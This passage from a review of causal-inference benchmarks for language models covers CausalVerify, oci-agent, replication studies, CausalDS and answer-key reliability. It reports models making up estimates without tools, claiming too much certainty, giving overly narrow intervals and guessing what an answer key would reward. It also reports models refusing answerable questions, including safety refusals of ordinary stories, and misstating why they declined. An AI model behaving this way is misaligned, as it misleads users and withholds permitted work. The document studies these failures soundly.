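The pilot also suggests that many of these failures are avoidable. GPT-5.6, which wasn't in the main study, used the reference designs under a similar single-attempt rule, and its programs ran and gave the right answer on all 120 datasets. Six papers are too few to be sure, but the main study's results for older models are probably a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

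A second attempt helps more with broken code than with wrong estimates. Zhang and colleagues gave 141 failed analyses from the main study one more try. Models whose program hadn't run were shown the error message, and the others were told only that their results were outside the tolerance. On the retry, 22.9% of the analyses that hadn't run recovered the reference on at least one dataset, compared with 7.1% of those that had run but produced no correct results. The models kept their own designs in this experiment, so it doesn't show how far a retry would raise the 51.5%.

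### Was it the design or the conventions?

In the fourth step, the model receives the reference design and a list of coding conventions: which standard error formula to use, how to count degrees of freedom, which observations to include and what units to report. A model working from its own design has only whatever conventions it wrote down itself. The rise from 15.0% to 51.5% therefore measures the combined effect of a better design and more detailed instructions.

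Rules about standard errors explain little of the rise in recovery. If one checks only the estimate, recovery still rises from 21.1% to 53.6%. But conventions about units and samples affect the estimate too.

The substitution helped the designs that reviewers judged acceptable more than the ones they rejected, which suggests that it did not work mainly by correcting bad designs. The figures below are calculated from rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

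| Verdict on the model's design | Designs | Recovery with own design | Recovery with reference design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 140 | About 19% | About 59% |
| Rejected | 47 | About 4% | About 30% |

Accepted designs led to the right estimate and standard error less than a fifth of the time, partly because many of their programs didn't run. Among the programs that did run, only 38.7% of results matched the reference. The reviewers had excused many differences that a model couldn't have settled from the brief, but those differences can still change the result. For example, if the brief doesn't say which years to include, a model can't be blamed for choosing the wrong ones, but its estimate will still be wrong.

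The recovery rates for the rejected designs also show that the model matters. In the fourth step, all models worked from the same reference designs, yet those that had proposed a bad design for a paper had half the recovery rate of those that had proposed a good one. Perhaps weaker models are worse at both planning and coding, or some papers are harder.

A fairer test of the design alone would let models keep their own designs but give them the conventions for units, samples and standard errors. Without that comparison, the paired test supports only the conclusion that complete instructions greatly improve the estimate, and that a design that names the right method, treatment and comparison is often far from complete.

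### Claude models and six new papers

Claude agents helped to write the reference designs and conventions, so the two Claude models in the study may have found them easier to follow. These two models did have the highest recovery rates with the reference designs. Leaving them out lowers the overall recovery rate from 15.0% to 9.3% with the models' own designs and from 51.5% to 39.4% with the reference designs. The gain is still about 30 points, so it doesn't depend on the Claude models.

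Zhang and colleagues then built six new pairs of papers and twins, using construction rules set in advance. Recovery on these pairs rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. The result was in the same direction as before, but the details are less convincing.

| New pairs | Own design | Reference design | Own design, no Claude | Reference design, no Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 8.3% | 22.2% | 2.7% | 12.5% |
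| Last two | 1.1% | 28.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

On two of the first four pairs, models from different companies again gave identical wrong estimates. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the instructions had left a convention unspecified. They added the missing conventions and reran the models, and recovery with the reference design rose from 22.2% to 39.8%. The reference design was the same in both runs, so this is the best available evidence that conventions matter in their own right. The evidence is imperfect because they added the conventions after the first results, and some of the change could be luck.

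The last two pairs are the cleanest test because their conventions were complete from the start, but they also give the weakest result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the reference on every dataset, and no other model recovered it on any. Most of the others failed to produce a working program, and the two that did, o3 and DeepSeek, got wrong answers. The Claude models may be better at hard tasks, or they may share habits with the Claude agents that helped build the references. These two pairs don't show which explanation is right. References written by people, or by another company's model, would be more informative than more pairs of the same kind.

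### The same plan with different tools

Another way to study execution is to fix the plan and change the tools. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* with oci-agent, a system that Netflix built and released for analyses that rely on conditional exogeneity. A person writes the plan, including the treatment, outcome and confounders. A language model then fills in a prepared notebook that uses tested statistical code, and reviews the results in a second role, called the "critic".

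The notebook estimates two things for each person: the probability of treatment given their characteristics, e(X), and the outcome they would be expected to have with and without treatment, μ₁(X) and μ₀(X). With T as the treatment and Y as the outcome, it calculates

φ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T(Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

and averages φ over everyone to get the ATE. The first two terms are the predicted effect. The others correct it using the errors in the predictions, giving more weight to people whose treatment was unexpected. The method is "doubly robust", which means that in large samples it gives the right answer if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome predictions are right, provided there is no unmeasured confounding.

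Chou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same plans for ten artificial datasets with known effects. They compared five setups:

- the plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file;
- the plan with the whole dataset pasted into the prompt;
- the plan and the ability to write and run Python;
- the same, with an instruction to use double machine learning, which removes the predictable part of the treatment and outcome before relating them;
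- the full oci-agent workflow.

With only the first setup, the model made up estimates that were unrelated to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets and had the smallest errors and best-calibrated intervals of the five setups. Doing better than the first setup shows little, because a model that can't run code can't calculate a regression on a large file. The comparison with the two coding setups is more useful, since in those the model had the right plan, the data and the ability to run code, but still did worse than with the full workflow.

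The same thing happened with real data. An experiment in the United States found that a job training programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. Researchers have long used it to test non-experimental methods by replacing its control group with people from national surveys. The survey respondents earned far more to begin with, so a plain comparison wrongly suggests that the training lowered earnings, by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other.

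Because a model might remember the famous answer of $1,794, Chou and colleagues resampled the data and renamed the columns. To check that the disguise worked, they also changed the size of the true effect, and the model's estimates changed with it. On 20 disguised versions of the data, the full workflow had a median error of 19% with the easier survey and 52% with the harder one. When the model wrote its own code, its error was often larger than the effect, whether or not the instructions mentioned double machine learning.

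An error of 52% is still large for a correct plan and well-tested code. The harder survey contains few people similar enough to the trainees to compare with them, and better code can't fix that. The critic did not approve the estimates from that survey in all but one run.

A case from Netflix's own work is harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a plan for estimating how much a new type of entertainment helps keep subscribers. Without oci-agent, the model ran a sensible linear regression. With oci-agent, it produced an estimate a quarter as large. Most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment, so the workflow dropped everyone whose estimated probability of trying it was below 10% or above 90%.

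Dropping those people cut the estimate to a quarter, but it also changed the causal quantity, from an average over all subscribers to an average over the ones who might plausibly have gone either way. Both estimates could therefore be right, each for its own group. The example shows how much a step that looks like data cleaning can change an estimate, but not which estimate is better, because nobody knows the true effect in either group.

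Chou and colleagues were testing their own product, with one model and only a few datasets in each comparison. They also report a test in which the model without tools had smaller errors than the workflow. The test used artificial school data where the differences between groups of pupils were close to zero, and the model had smaller errors because it guessed numbers near zero. Its guesses were almost uncorrelated with the true differences. The advantage of guessing disappeared when they built a dataset with larger differences.

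### Rebuilding published results from a description

A paper's methods section is also a kind of plan, and a more realistic one than a benchmark's reference design. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could follow such plans. They chose 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a detailed description of each paper's methods and copies of its tables with the numbers removed. Agents then had to fill in the tables using the description and the data, without seeing the paper or its code.

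Unlike the models in the paired test, these agents could run their programs, read the errors and try again. They produced usable results for at least 92% of the papers, but left between 12% and 33% of the individual coefficients blank. The coefficients they did produce had the same sign as the original 75% to 91% of the time. Always guessing a positive sign would have scored 68%, only 7 points below the weakest agent. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates differed from the original by no more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. This is a lenient standard, because the range it allows is almost four times as wide as the one in the paired test.

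GPT-5.4 had both the best and worst scores for the sign of the estimate, with 91% in a software framework called OpenCode and 75% in another, mini-SWE-agent. The framework determines how a model reads files, runs code and responds to errors. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 did more than twice as many operations as most other agents, and it cost more. A score for execution therefore measures a model and its framework together, and a single-attempt test may be a poor guide to how the same model performs with better tools.

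Agents following the same plan could produce different estimates. Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 of the papers twice more with the same descriptions. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs, the two estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. Most tables received similar grades each time, but a user who needed one particular number could get a very different one by running the agent again.

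Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the errors. The model attributed them most often to gaps or mistakes in the papers' descriptions, followed by mistakes by the agents. For example, one paper didn't explain how its data recorded party membership. Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode were following the same plan, but Claude Code assumed that the code 100 meant Democrat, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed that 200 did.

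The exact shares are uncertain. When people checked 49 of these explanations, they agreed with the stated cause in 33 cases and were unsure about another 10. In a subset of papers, a different language model attributed 45% of the errors to the agents, compared with 33% for the original model. Both models attributed many errors to other causes.

Small omissions from a description of methods can matter a lot. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Given only the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the original sign and statistical significance for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but they matched the exact published results about 1% of the time or less. Given the original code, both could reproduce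 the results exactly.

Alizadeh and colleagues traced much of the gap to four choices that appear in the analysis code but not in the paper. These were how to treat the number 999,996, which marks a missing answer about household income; how to record self-employment for people outside the labour force; how to group education levels from different years; and which country to use as the baseline. Together, such choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. In the made-up mailing, analysis C went wrong because of a similar number that marks missing records. An evaluator would call this a coding mistake, but it is equally a gap in the instructions if neither the plan nor the data notes explain the number.

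Agents' estimates can be very consistent once the most important choice is fixed. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents independently studied how trading volume in a stock market fund had changed over the same ten years. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure, it spanned only 0.11 to 0.25 points.

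These questions were about trends, not causal effects, so the agents had no identification problem to solve. Even so, the result suggests that agents that can test and correct their code add little random error on a well-defined task. The result didn't hold for every question. On the market efficiency question, when Gao and Xiao grouped the agents by their most important choice, the estimates within some groups varied as much as the full set because several smaller choices still differed. Agents can also agree closely without being accurate, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek did when they both reported 5.075.

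## Can a model tell when the data cannot answer the question?

Nearly every question in the benchmarks described so far has an answer. An evaluator can check whether a model picked the right causal quantity, but the model never loses marks for always choosing a quantity and a design. Real users can ask for effects that no analysis of their data could reveal, and a model should tell them when they do.

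Published research is a poor source of unanswerable questions, because researchers tend to publish the ones they could answer. Leban and colleagues drew on earlier benchmarks and collections of studies to make part of CausalDS resemble real work, and 99.6% of the effects in those sources were identifiable. They had to create unanswerable questions themselves to test whether models abstain when the data cannot answer the question.

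### Two explanations for the same data

An effect is not identifiable if two states of the world would produce the same data but have different effects. The simplest case has an unobserved common cause U, a treatment D and an outcome Y:

U → D, U → Y, D → Y

Suppose half of a town's registered voters vote in November. In January, 75% of them vote again, compared with 35% of the people who stayed at home in November. Nobody sent a letter, and nobody recorded interest in politics. Two explanations fit equally well:

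- Habit: interest in politics makes no difference. Voting in November raises anyone's chance of voting in January from 35% to 75%, so the ATE is 40 percentage points.
- Interest: half the town is keen on politics. Keen people have a 90% chance of voting in November and an 80% chance in January, whatever they did in November. For everyone else the chances are 10% and 30%. The ATE is zero.

More records wouldn't help distinguish between the two explanations. That would take a measure of each person's interest or an instrumental variable, and this file has neither.

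The same problem comes up when companies develop language models. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a case where the true effect of a design change on users can't be identified from a judge's scores alone.

### What an instrument leaves out

A valid instrument helps, but it usually doesn't reveal the average effect for everyone. In the made-up mailing, the letter brought 60% of people to the polls, and voting raised their later turnout by 0.10. Suppose another 20% vote in the first election with or without a letter, and 20% never do. Their later turnout is 60% and 45%. The average effect is then

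ATE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (0.60 − a) + 0.2 × (b − 0.45)

Here a is what the constant voters' later turnout would have been if they had stayed at home, and b is what the constant abstainers' later turnout would have been if they had voted. The letter changes neither group's behaviour, so no data on a or b exist. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives an ATE of −0.11, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives 0.29. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly known LATE, the ATE could be anywhere between these two values.

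For outcomes with two values, *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) shows that filling in the extremes like this gives the same limits as a formula Balke and Pearl published in 1997. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) notes that these limits are tight. An analyst can therefore narrow them only with more information or stronger assumptions. Recording people's characteristics can sometimes narrow them a lot.

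The width of the range is the share of people whom the instrument doesn't move. That is 40 points here, but it would be 95 points for the Michigan letter, which moved about one recipient in twenty.

Stronger conditions would identify the ATE. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes one such condition, an instrument so strong that some of its values make treatment almost certain and others make it almost impossible. Analysts can also assume that the effect is the same for everyone, which makes the LATE and the ATE equal. The data can't confirm that assumption, and the theory of voting habits gives no reason to believe it.

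### How CausalDS tests abstention

Leban and colleagues released CausalDS in July 2026 and have since updated it. A program samples a causal graph, and a language model names the variables, writes a short story that mentions every arrow, and checks the story for missing or reversed arrows. The program then generates data from equations that match the graph. The builders therefore know the true effect and can use software to work out whether the graph identifies it.

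In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Unmeasured soil permeability affects both. The task is to name the variables an analyst must not control for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion for the whole population. The subsidy is a valid instrument, but the correct answer is that this average effect is not identifiable.

When the data cannot answer the question, a model gets credit only if it abstains. It also fails if it abstains when the effect is identifiable, so abstaining often is not enough for a high pass rate.

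CausalDS can make the data messier without changing the causal problem. It replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives the true values for only 15% of the rows in the mildest version and 4% in the harshest. Each noisy column depends on a single variable, so the noise can't add a confounder or an instrument. The noise mostly tests estimation, since on the harder of the two exams the models' median errors grew five- to fifteen-fold between the mildest and harshest versions, while their pass rates moved by less than 20 points and in no consistent direction.

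### Which models abstain?

Twelve models took each of two exams three times. The "realistic" exam has 100 questions, 16 of them unanswerable, and the hard exam has 200, 56 of them unanswerable. The builders chose the share of unanswerable questions even for the realistic exam, because published studies don't show how often users ask them.

All twelve models could read the causal graph from a story. They recovered it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, and three of the six misses were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1.

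The models differed far more in judging which questions can be answered given the graph. In the table below, "answerable" is the share of identifiable questions with a discrete answer, such as a sign or a yes or no, that the model got right. "Abstention" is the share of correct decisions among questions that had no answer or that the model declined to answer.

| Model | Answerable, realistic | Abstention, realistic | Answerable, hard | Abstention, hard |
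|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 87.7% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.0% | 54.6% | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 98.0% | 47.9% | 85.7% | 63.4% |
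| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 89.8% | 41.2% | 76.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 86.1% | 48.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5% | 29.1% | 69.5% | 35.2% |

On the realistic exam, several models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Without the unanswerable questions, Claude Opus 4.8 would have ranked first, and GPT-6 Astra would have been level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, just behind DeepSeek.

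Safety refusals count as failures, which lowers Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the realistic exam. Before building the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed 67 of 686 candidate stories because Fable had refused them, so its results on the two exams aren't directly comparable.

### Why models claim too much

Across both exams, models treated an unidentifiable effect as identifiable 796 times, mostly in problems with an instrument. The main graph contained an instrument in 502 of those cases, and a larger graph contained something that looked like one in another 243. Models did much better when a hidden common cause came with two noisy proxies and no instrument, and ten of the twelve correctly abstained more than 92% of the time in that setting.

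The irrigation question shows how this happens. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right on all three attempts, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude Fable 5.1 on one, while seven models got it wrong every time. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy identifies only a local average treatment effect (LATE), then guessed that the question came from a course whose answer key would ignore the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that was not in the question. Qwen 3.6 checked that the subsidy was a valid instrument, but not whose effect it would identify.

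Some of these errors may reflect the wording of the questions. The prompt for naming an identification method includes an instruction not to assume a particular functional form or an equal effect for everyone. The published prompt for estimating an effect lacks this instruction and includes only one to return "null" if the ATE is not identifiable. On unanswerable questions in the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained 88% of the time when asked about identification and 52% when asked for an estimate. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 79% and 36%. Both models may have made assumptions that the estimation prompt didn't rule out. But Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek abstained slightly more often when asked for an estimate, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

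The scoring also gives no credit for partial answers. A model would fail if it reported a range for the ATE, such as −0.11 to 0.29 in the mailing example. Many analysts would consider this the most informative honest answer. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing whether a model adopts their standard of identification, which excludes some defensible analyses.

### Why models refuse too much

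The opposite mistake was rarer, with 261 cases, and often involved a "front-door" design. Suppose voting in November affects voting in January only because campaigns phone people who voted in November, and interest in politics affects who gets a call only through November voting. An analyst can then estimate how voting in November affects calls, and how calls affect January turnout among people with the same November record. Combining the two estimates gives the effect of November voting on January voting, even if nobody measures interest in politics, which affects both. Models often detected the unobserved common cause and concluded too quickly that the effect could not be estimated.

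Noisy data can also make a model refuse to answer. In a small test, Leban and colleagues gave two models the same ten identifiable problems with different amounts of noise. Kimi K2.6 answered all ten with clean data and with moderate noise, but declined two when the noise was worse. It attributed the refusals to the causal graph, which hadn't changed.

Many models were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Qwen 3.6 abstained at least once on each of the realistic exam's five unanswerable identification questions, but it abstained on all three attempts for only one. A user who asks once may therefore get a confident estimate that the same model would have declined to give on another try.

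### Intervals that are too narrow

When an effect is identifiable, a model still has to judge how precisely it has estimated that effect. Leban and colleagues collected 2,231 intervals that models presented as 95% intervals for an effect. Only 39% contained the true value. That share was 79% with clean data and 29% with the harshest noise.

Of the 1,358 intervals that missed, they classify 72% as centred on the truth but too narrow. A typical interval in this group needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. One likely reason is that models reconstruct a variable from noisy measurements and calculate the standard error as if they had observed it directly. Nearly all of these intervals came from ordinary methods, such as resampling the data, and the intervals that succeeded came from much the same methods.

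"Centred on the truth" is a generous description, however, because the scoring rule accepts large relative errors when the true effect is small. Leban and colleagues divide the gap between the estimate and the true effect by one plus the size of the true effect, and accept results up to 0.25. In one front-door problem the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed most of the effect, but it counted as acceptable because its error under this rule was only about 0.09. Any estimate between about −0.40 and 0.16 would have been accepted, including some with the wrong sign. Some of the misses in this group are therefore poor estimates of small effects, and wider intervals alone would not make those estimates useful.

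### How the composite score reverses the ranking

The composite CausalDS score, for which lower is better, combines three results:

Score = w₁ × (1 − pass rate) + w₂ × S + w₃ × F

The pass rate covers discrete answers and abstention. S measures errors in numerical answers, and F measures errors in answers that are sets or graphs, which were close to zero for most models. Each weight is the share of questions in that group. S is itself an average:

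S = (n_point × median point error + n_interval × mean interval loss) / (n_point + n_interval)

For a 95% interval from L to U and a true effect τ, the loss is

((U − L) + 40 × distance from τ to the interval) / (1 + |τ|)

The distance is zero if the interval contains τ, and the loss can't exceed 10. If the true effect is 0.5, for example, an interval from 0.30 to 0.55 has a loss of 0.17. An interval from 0.30 to 0.40 has a loss of 2.73, despite being narrower.

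The penalty is heavy so that, without the cap, a model would minimise its expected loss by reporting its honest 95% interval. But a wrong discrete answer, such as a false claim that an effect is identifiable, adds only 1 to the total before averaging, while one very overconfident interval can add 10.

This explains why GPT-5.5 came eleventh of twelve overall despite having the third-best pass rate on the realistic exam, and why GPT-6 Astra came fourth despite having the best pass rate on the hard exam. The contributions below are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

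| Exam and model | Pass rate | Added by discrete errors | Added by numerical errors | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.013 | 0.198 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Realistic, GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.066 | 0.494 | 0.560 | 11 |
| Hard, GLM 5.3 | 73.0% | 0.142 | 0.417 | 0.559 | 1 |
| Hard, GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 0.047 | 0.686 | 0.733 | 4 |

Only 14 questions on the realistic exam require an interval, but they account for roughly four-fifths of GPT-5.5's score. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.10 over GLM 5.3 by making fewer discrete errors but lost about 0.27 on numerical answers. A few of its intervals were so bad that, without the cap, its average interval loss would have been 41.8, compared with 1.6 for GLM 5.3.

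Both models rank where they do because interval losses are on a larger scale. The number of questions in each group isn't the cause, since giving the three groups equal weight doesn't change either model's rank. Leban and colleagues publish a second summary, which ranks the models on each of the three results and averages the ranks, so the size of an error no longer matters. On that measure, GPT-5.5 rises to eighth on the realistic exam, and GPT-6 Astra rises to second on the hard exam, behind Claude Fable 5.1.

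The formula also penalises wrong refusals lightly. If a model wrongly declines to give an interval, the question moves into the discrete group and adds 1 to the total, instead of up to 10. A program that replied "not identifiable" to all 200 questions on the hard exam would get 56 right, a pass rate of 28%. Its 144 wrong answers would give it a composite score of 0.72, which would put it in fourth place, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

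## How far can the answer keys be trusted?

In CausalDS, software computes the correct answers from the causal graphs behind the data. This isn't possible for benchmarks built from real studies, so people or language models write the answer keys. An answer that differs from the key may be wrong, but it may also use another name for the same thing or come from a different defensible analysis.

The reliability of the answer key matters in CausalReasoningBenchmark because two groups of errors account for 52 of the 108 failed specifications. In 28 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 gave the causal quantity as LATE when the reference was CATE. In 24 conditional exogeneity questions, it called the study a randomised trial.

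### LATE or CATE?

In a "sharp" regression discontinuity, everyone above the cutoff c gets the treatment and nobody below it does. The jump in outcomes at the cutoff is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = c]

where R is the running variable. Sawarni and colleagues label this a CATE, and think that GPT-5.3 confused it with the effect for compliers in an instrumental variable design.

However, researchers don't agree on what to call this effect. *A Note on Doubly Robust Estimator in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) describes CATE as the common name, which supports the answer key. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) supports the model, since it says the effect near the cutoff is "often called" a local average treatment effect. A set of course slides, *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, gives the formula above for a sharp design and calls it the "local average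 treatment effect at the cutoff".

Other authors call it an ATE. *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) uses "the ATE at the cutoff". *Modified BART for Learning Heterogeneous Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) also uses ATE, which it describes as common practice in the field, and keeps CATE for averages that take further characteristics into account. The answer key would be wrong by that convention too.

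Sawarni and colleagues took some of their questions from Scott Cunningham's textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*. Its chapter *Regression Discontinuity* describes the effect of legal drinking on deaths at age 21 as "quite literally a local effect". A model trained on many such texts is likely to associate regression discontinuity with the word "local".

In a sharp design, the two labels also describe the same number. A complier is someone who gets the treatment if they are above the cutoff and doesn't if they are below it. That is true of everybody at the cutoff, so

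E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = c, complier] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = c]

The average effect for everyone at the cutoff differs from the average for compliers in a fuzzy design, where crossing the cutoff only makes treatment more likely. *Semiparametric Inference for Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (2024) defines both for that case. Estimating the average for everyone at the cutoff typically requires assuming that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes once the analyst has adjusted for recorded characteristics. If that assumption fails, an analyst can still estimate the average for compliers at the cutoff, provided that crossing the cutoff discourages nobody from taking the treatment. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review, also interprets the fuzzy estimate as the average for compliers at the cutoff. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives this quantity the long but clear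 name "local complier average causal effect".

The stricter reading is defensible because CausalReasoningBenchmark has a third label, CLATE, for compliers with a given characteristic. With all three labels available, LATE could mean compliers in the whole population, which would be wrong for an effect at a cutoff. But a model would need to know that the benchmark uses the labels this way. Sawarni and colleagues list LATE as the typical quantity for instruments and ATT for difference-in-differences when they describe the required entries, but they list none for regression discontinuity. Their published prompt contains instructions to follow a schema, but doesn't itself explain how to name an effect at a cutoff.

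I therefore expect most of the 28 cases to be disagreements about terminology. Some may still be real misunderstandings, because a model that writes LATE whenever a design resembles an instrument would give the same answer as one that understood the effect. Asking for the formula, or for a description of the people the effect covers, would help distinguish the two.

Neither label distinguishes the effect exactly at the cutoff from the average effect for everyone within some distance of it, so two analysts could both write CATE and mean different groups. *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* draws this distinction, which may matter more. The average effect applies to more people, but it requires assuming that treatment was as good as random throughout that range.

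Accepting LATE in all 28 cases would raise the full score from 37.9% to at most 54.0%, as calculated earlier. The score for regression discontinuity alone would rise from 5 of 44 questions to at most 33, or 75%. Regression discontinuity would then go from the lowest-scoring of the four main designs to the highest.

The true figures would be lower if some of the 28 answers also contained other mistakes, such as a wrong treatment column. Among all failed specifications, 45% had mistakes of more than one kind. If the same was true of these 28, about 15 would pass, and the overall score would be about 47%. This estimate is rough because regression discontinuity answers contained almost no mistakes in the controls, so they may have had fewer additional mistakes than the rest.

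### A trial with some of its treated children missing

The 24 "randomised trial" answers all concern the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), an American study from the 1980s. Researchers randomly assigned premature babies of low birth weight to either a programme that included specialist home visits or a control group, so "randomised trial" accurately describes the original study.

In 2011, the statistician Jennifer Hill turned the data into a test for causal methods. She removed the children of non-white mothers from the treated group but not from the control group, so the two groups were no longer comparable. She also replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones so that the true effects would be known. Other researchers have often reused this version. Sawarni and colleagues list a separate dataset for each of their 40 conditional exogeneity questions, so the benchmark probably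 contains many simulated versions of the same file.

The reference answer, conditional exogeneity, is right for Hill's version, but the model had little help reaching it. Sawarni and colleagues don't mention any warning in the notes that part of the treated group was missing.

Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" misled GPT-5.3. The model may instead have recognised a famous trial and drawn on training data about how it began. An evaluator could test both explanations by changing the word in one set of questions and disguising the study in another, much as Chou and colleagues disguised the job training data.

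Even so, the model could have compared the treated and untreated groups in the data. Under random assignment, about one of the 25 recorded characteristics would differ between them at the usual 5% significance level. Hill's deletion should produce more differences than that, because mothers' education and other circumstances vary with race in the United States. An analyst who doesn't know how people came to be treated should make this comparison before assuming that treatment was random.

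Unlike most of the LATE answers, these therefore look like a real mistake, but it is the same mistake repeated 24 times. Leaving out the study would raise the design score from 81% to as much as 94%, and the full score from 37.9% to as much as 44%. Adding a sentence to the notes to explain that researchers had removed some of the treated children might have had a similar effect.

### Three versions of one benchmark

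Sawarni and colleagues have published three versions of their results. They tested GPT-5 in the first and GPT-5.3 in the other two. The full specification scores for the two largest designs moved in opposite directions:

| Design | First version, GPT-5 | Second version, GPT-5.3 | Current version, GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 38.6% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Difference-in-differences | 25.4% | 52.2% | 59.7% |

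The fall in the full-pass rate for regression discontinuity isn't good evidence that GPT-5.3 is worse than GPT-5 at analysing cutoffs, because the label for the causal quantity is enough to explain it. In the current version, only 7 of GPT-5.3's 44 answers give the same causal quantity as the reference, so at most 16% could pass every check. In the first version, 38.6% of GPT-5's answers passed every check, so at least that many must have matched the reference's causal quantity. Perhaps GPT-5 wrote CATE more often, or perhaps the first answer key used different labels.

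The rise for difference-in-differences is harder to explain. Sawarni and colleagues say they plan to add questions and revise the metrics over time, but their paper doesn't list what changed between versions. The results give some clues, because the second and current versions both list results under the same model name.

Between those two versions, the number of questions rose from 173 to 174, with one more conditional exogeneity question. The number of difference-in-differences specifications that passed in full rose from 35 to 40, and the median error of that design's estimates fell from 27.0% to 9.7%. For each of the other three main designs, the median error changed by less than two percentage points. A large change in only one design suggests that Sawarni and colleagues revised some of its questions, datasets or reference answers.

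They also seem to have run the model again. In the second version, GPT-5.3 answered a question about gender quotas by controlling for women's representation in parliament, which is a mediator. In the current version, the model named no controls for the questions from that study, so some of the improvement may be variation between runs. Most of the difference-in-differences papers supply two questions each, so five more passes could come from as few as three papers.

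Across all designs, the full score rose from 34.1% to 37.9% between these versions even though the model stayed the same, so comparing scores from different versions can be misleading. Separating the effect of the model from that of the revisions would require running GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 on both the first and the current version.

### How 23 passing designs became 140

Zhang and colleagues document their revisions in much more detail. In the main study of CausalVerify's paired test, language-model agents compared 187 designs with the references. The number that passed depended on which differences counted:

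| Stage | Designs that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 23 | 12.3% |
| After dropping the field on conventions for statistical inference | 55 | 29.4% |
| After setting aside mismatches that the brief couldn't settle | 140 | 74.9% |

None of the 23 briefs that the models had read specified a convention for statistical inference, such as which observations the standard error should treat as related, so Zhang and colleagues' first change was to stop counting that field.

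For the second change, Zhang and colleagues treated a field as suspicious if at least eight of the nine designs for a paper had the same mismatch. The field went to a reviewer, also a language-model agent, which saw the reference, the brief and the source paper but not the models' designs. Zhang and colleagues then considered separately whether the source paper supported the reference and whether a model could have worked out the answer from the brief. If the paper supported the reference but the brief didn't contain enough information, they stopped scoring the field.

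They applied the same rule to similar mismatches made by only one or two models. Otherwise, a model would have been excused for a wrong guess only if most of the others had guessed wrong too.

Many of the excused mismatches concerned details that no reader of the brief could have known, such as which column of a results table the original authors preferred, a clustering rule in a footnote, or how many periods to lag an instrument. Zhang and colleagues set aside 318 mismatches and counted 75 as errors across all the valid designs, including a few they later excluded. About four-fifths of the apparent errors were differences over something the model hadn't been told. The 75 included misreadings of a clearly stated causal quantity, violations of a sample rule in the brief, and designs that contradicted themselves.

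The first pass rate, 12.3%, is how often a model independently arrived at the reference on every critical point. The last, 74.9%, is how often it avoided a critical mistake that it had enough information to avoid. The last rate is a fairer measure of skill, but the first also matters to a user who needs a complete analysis.

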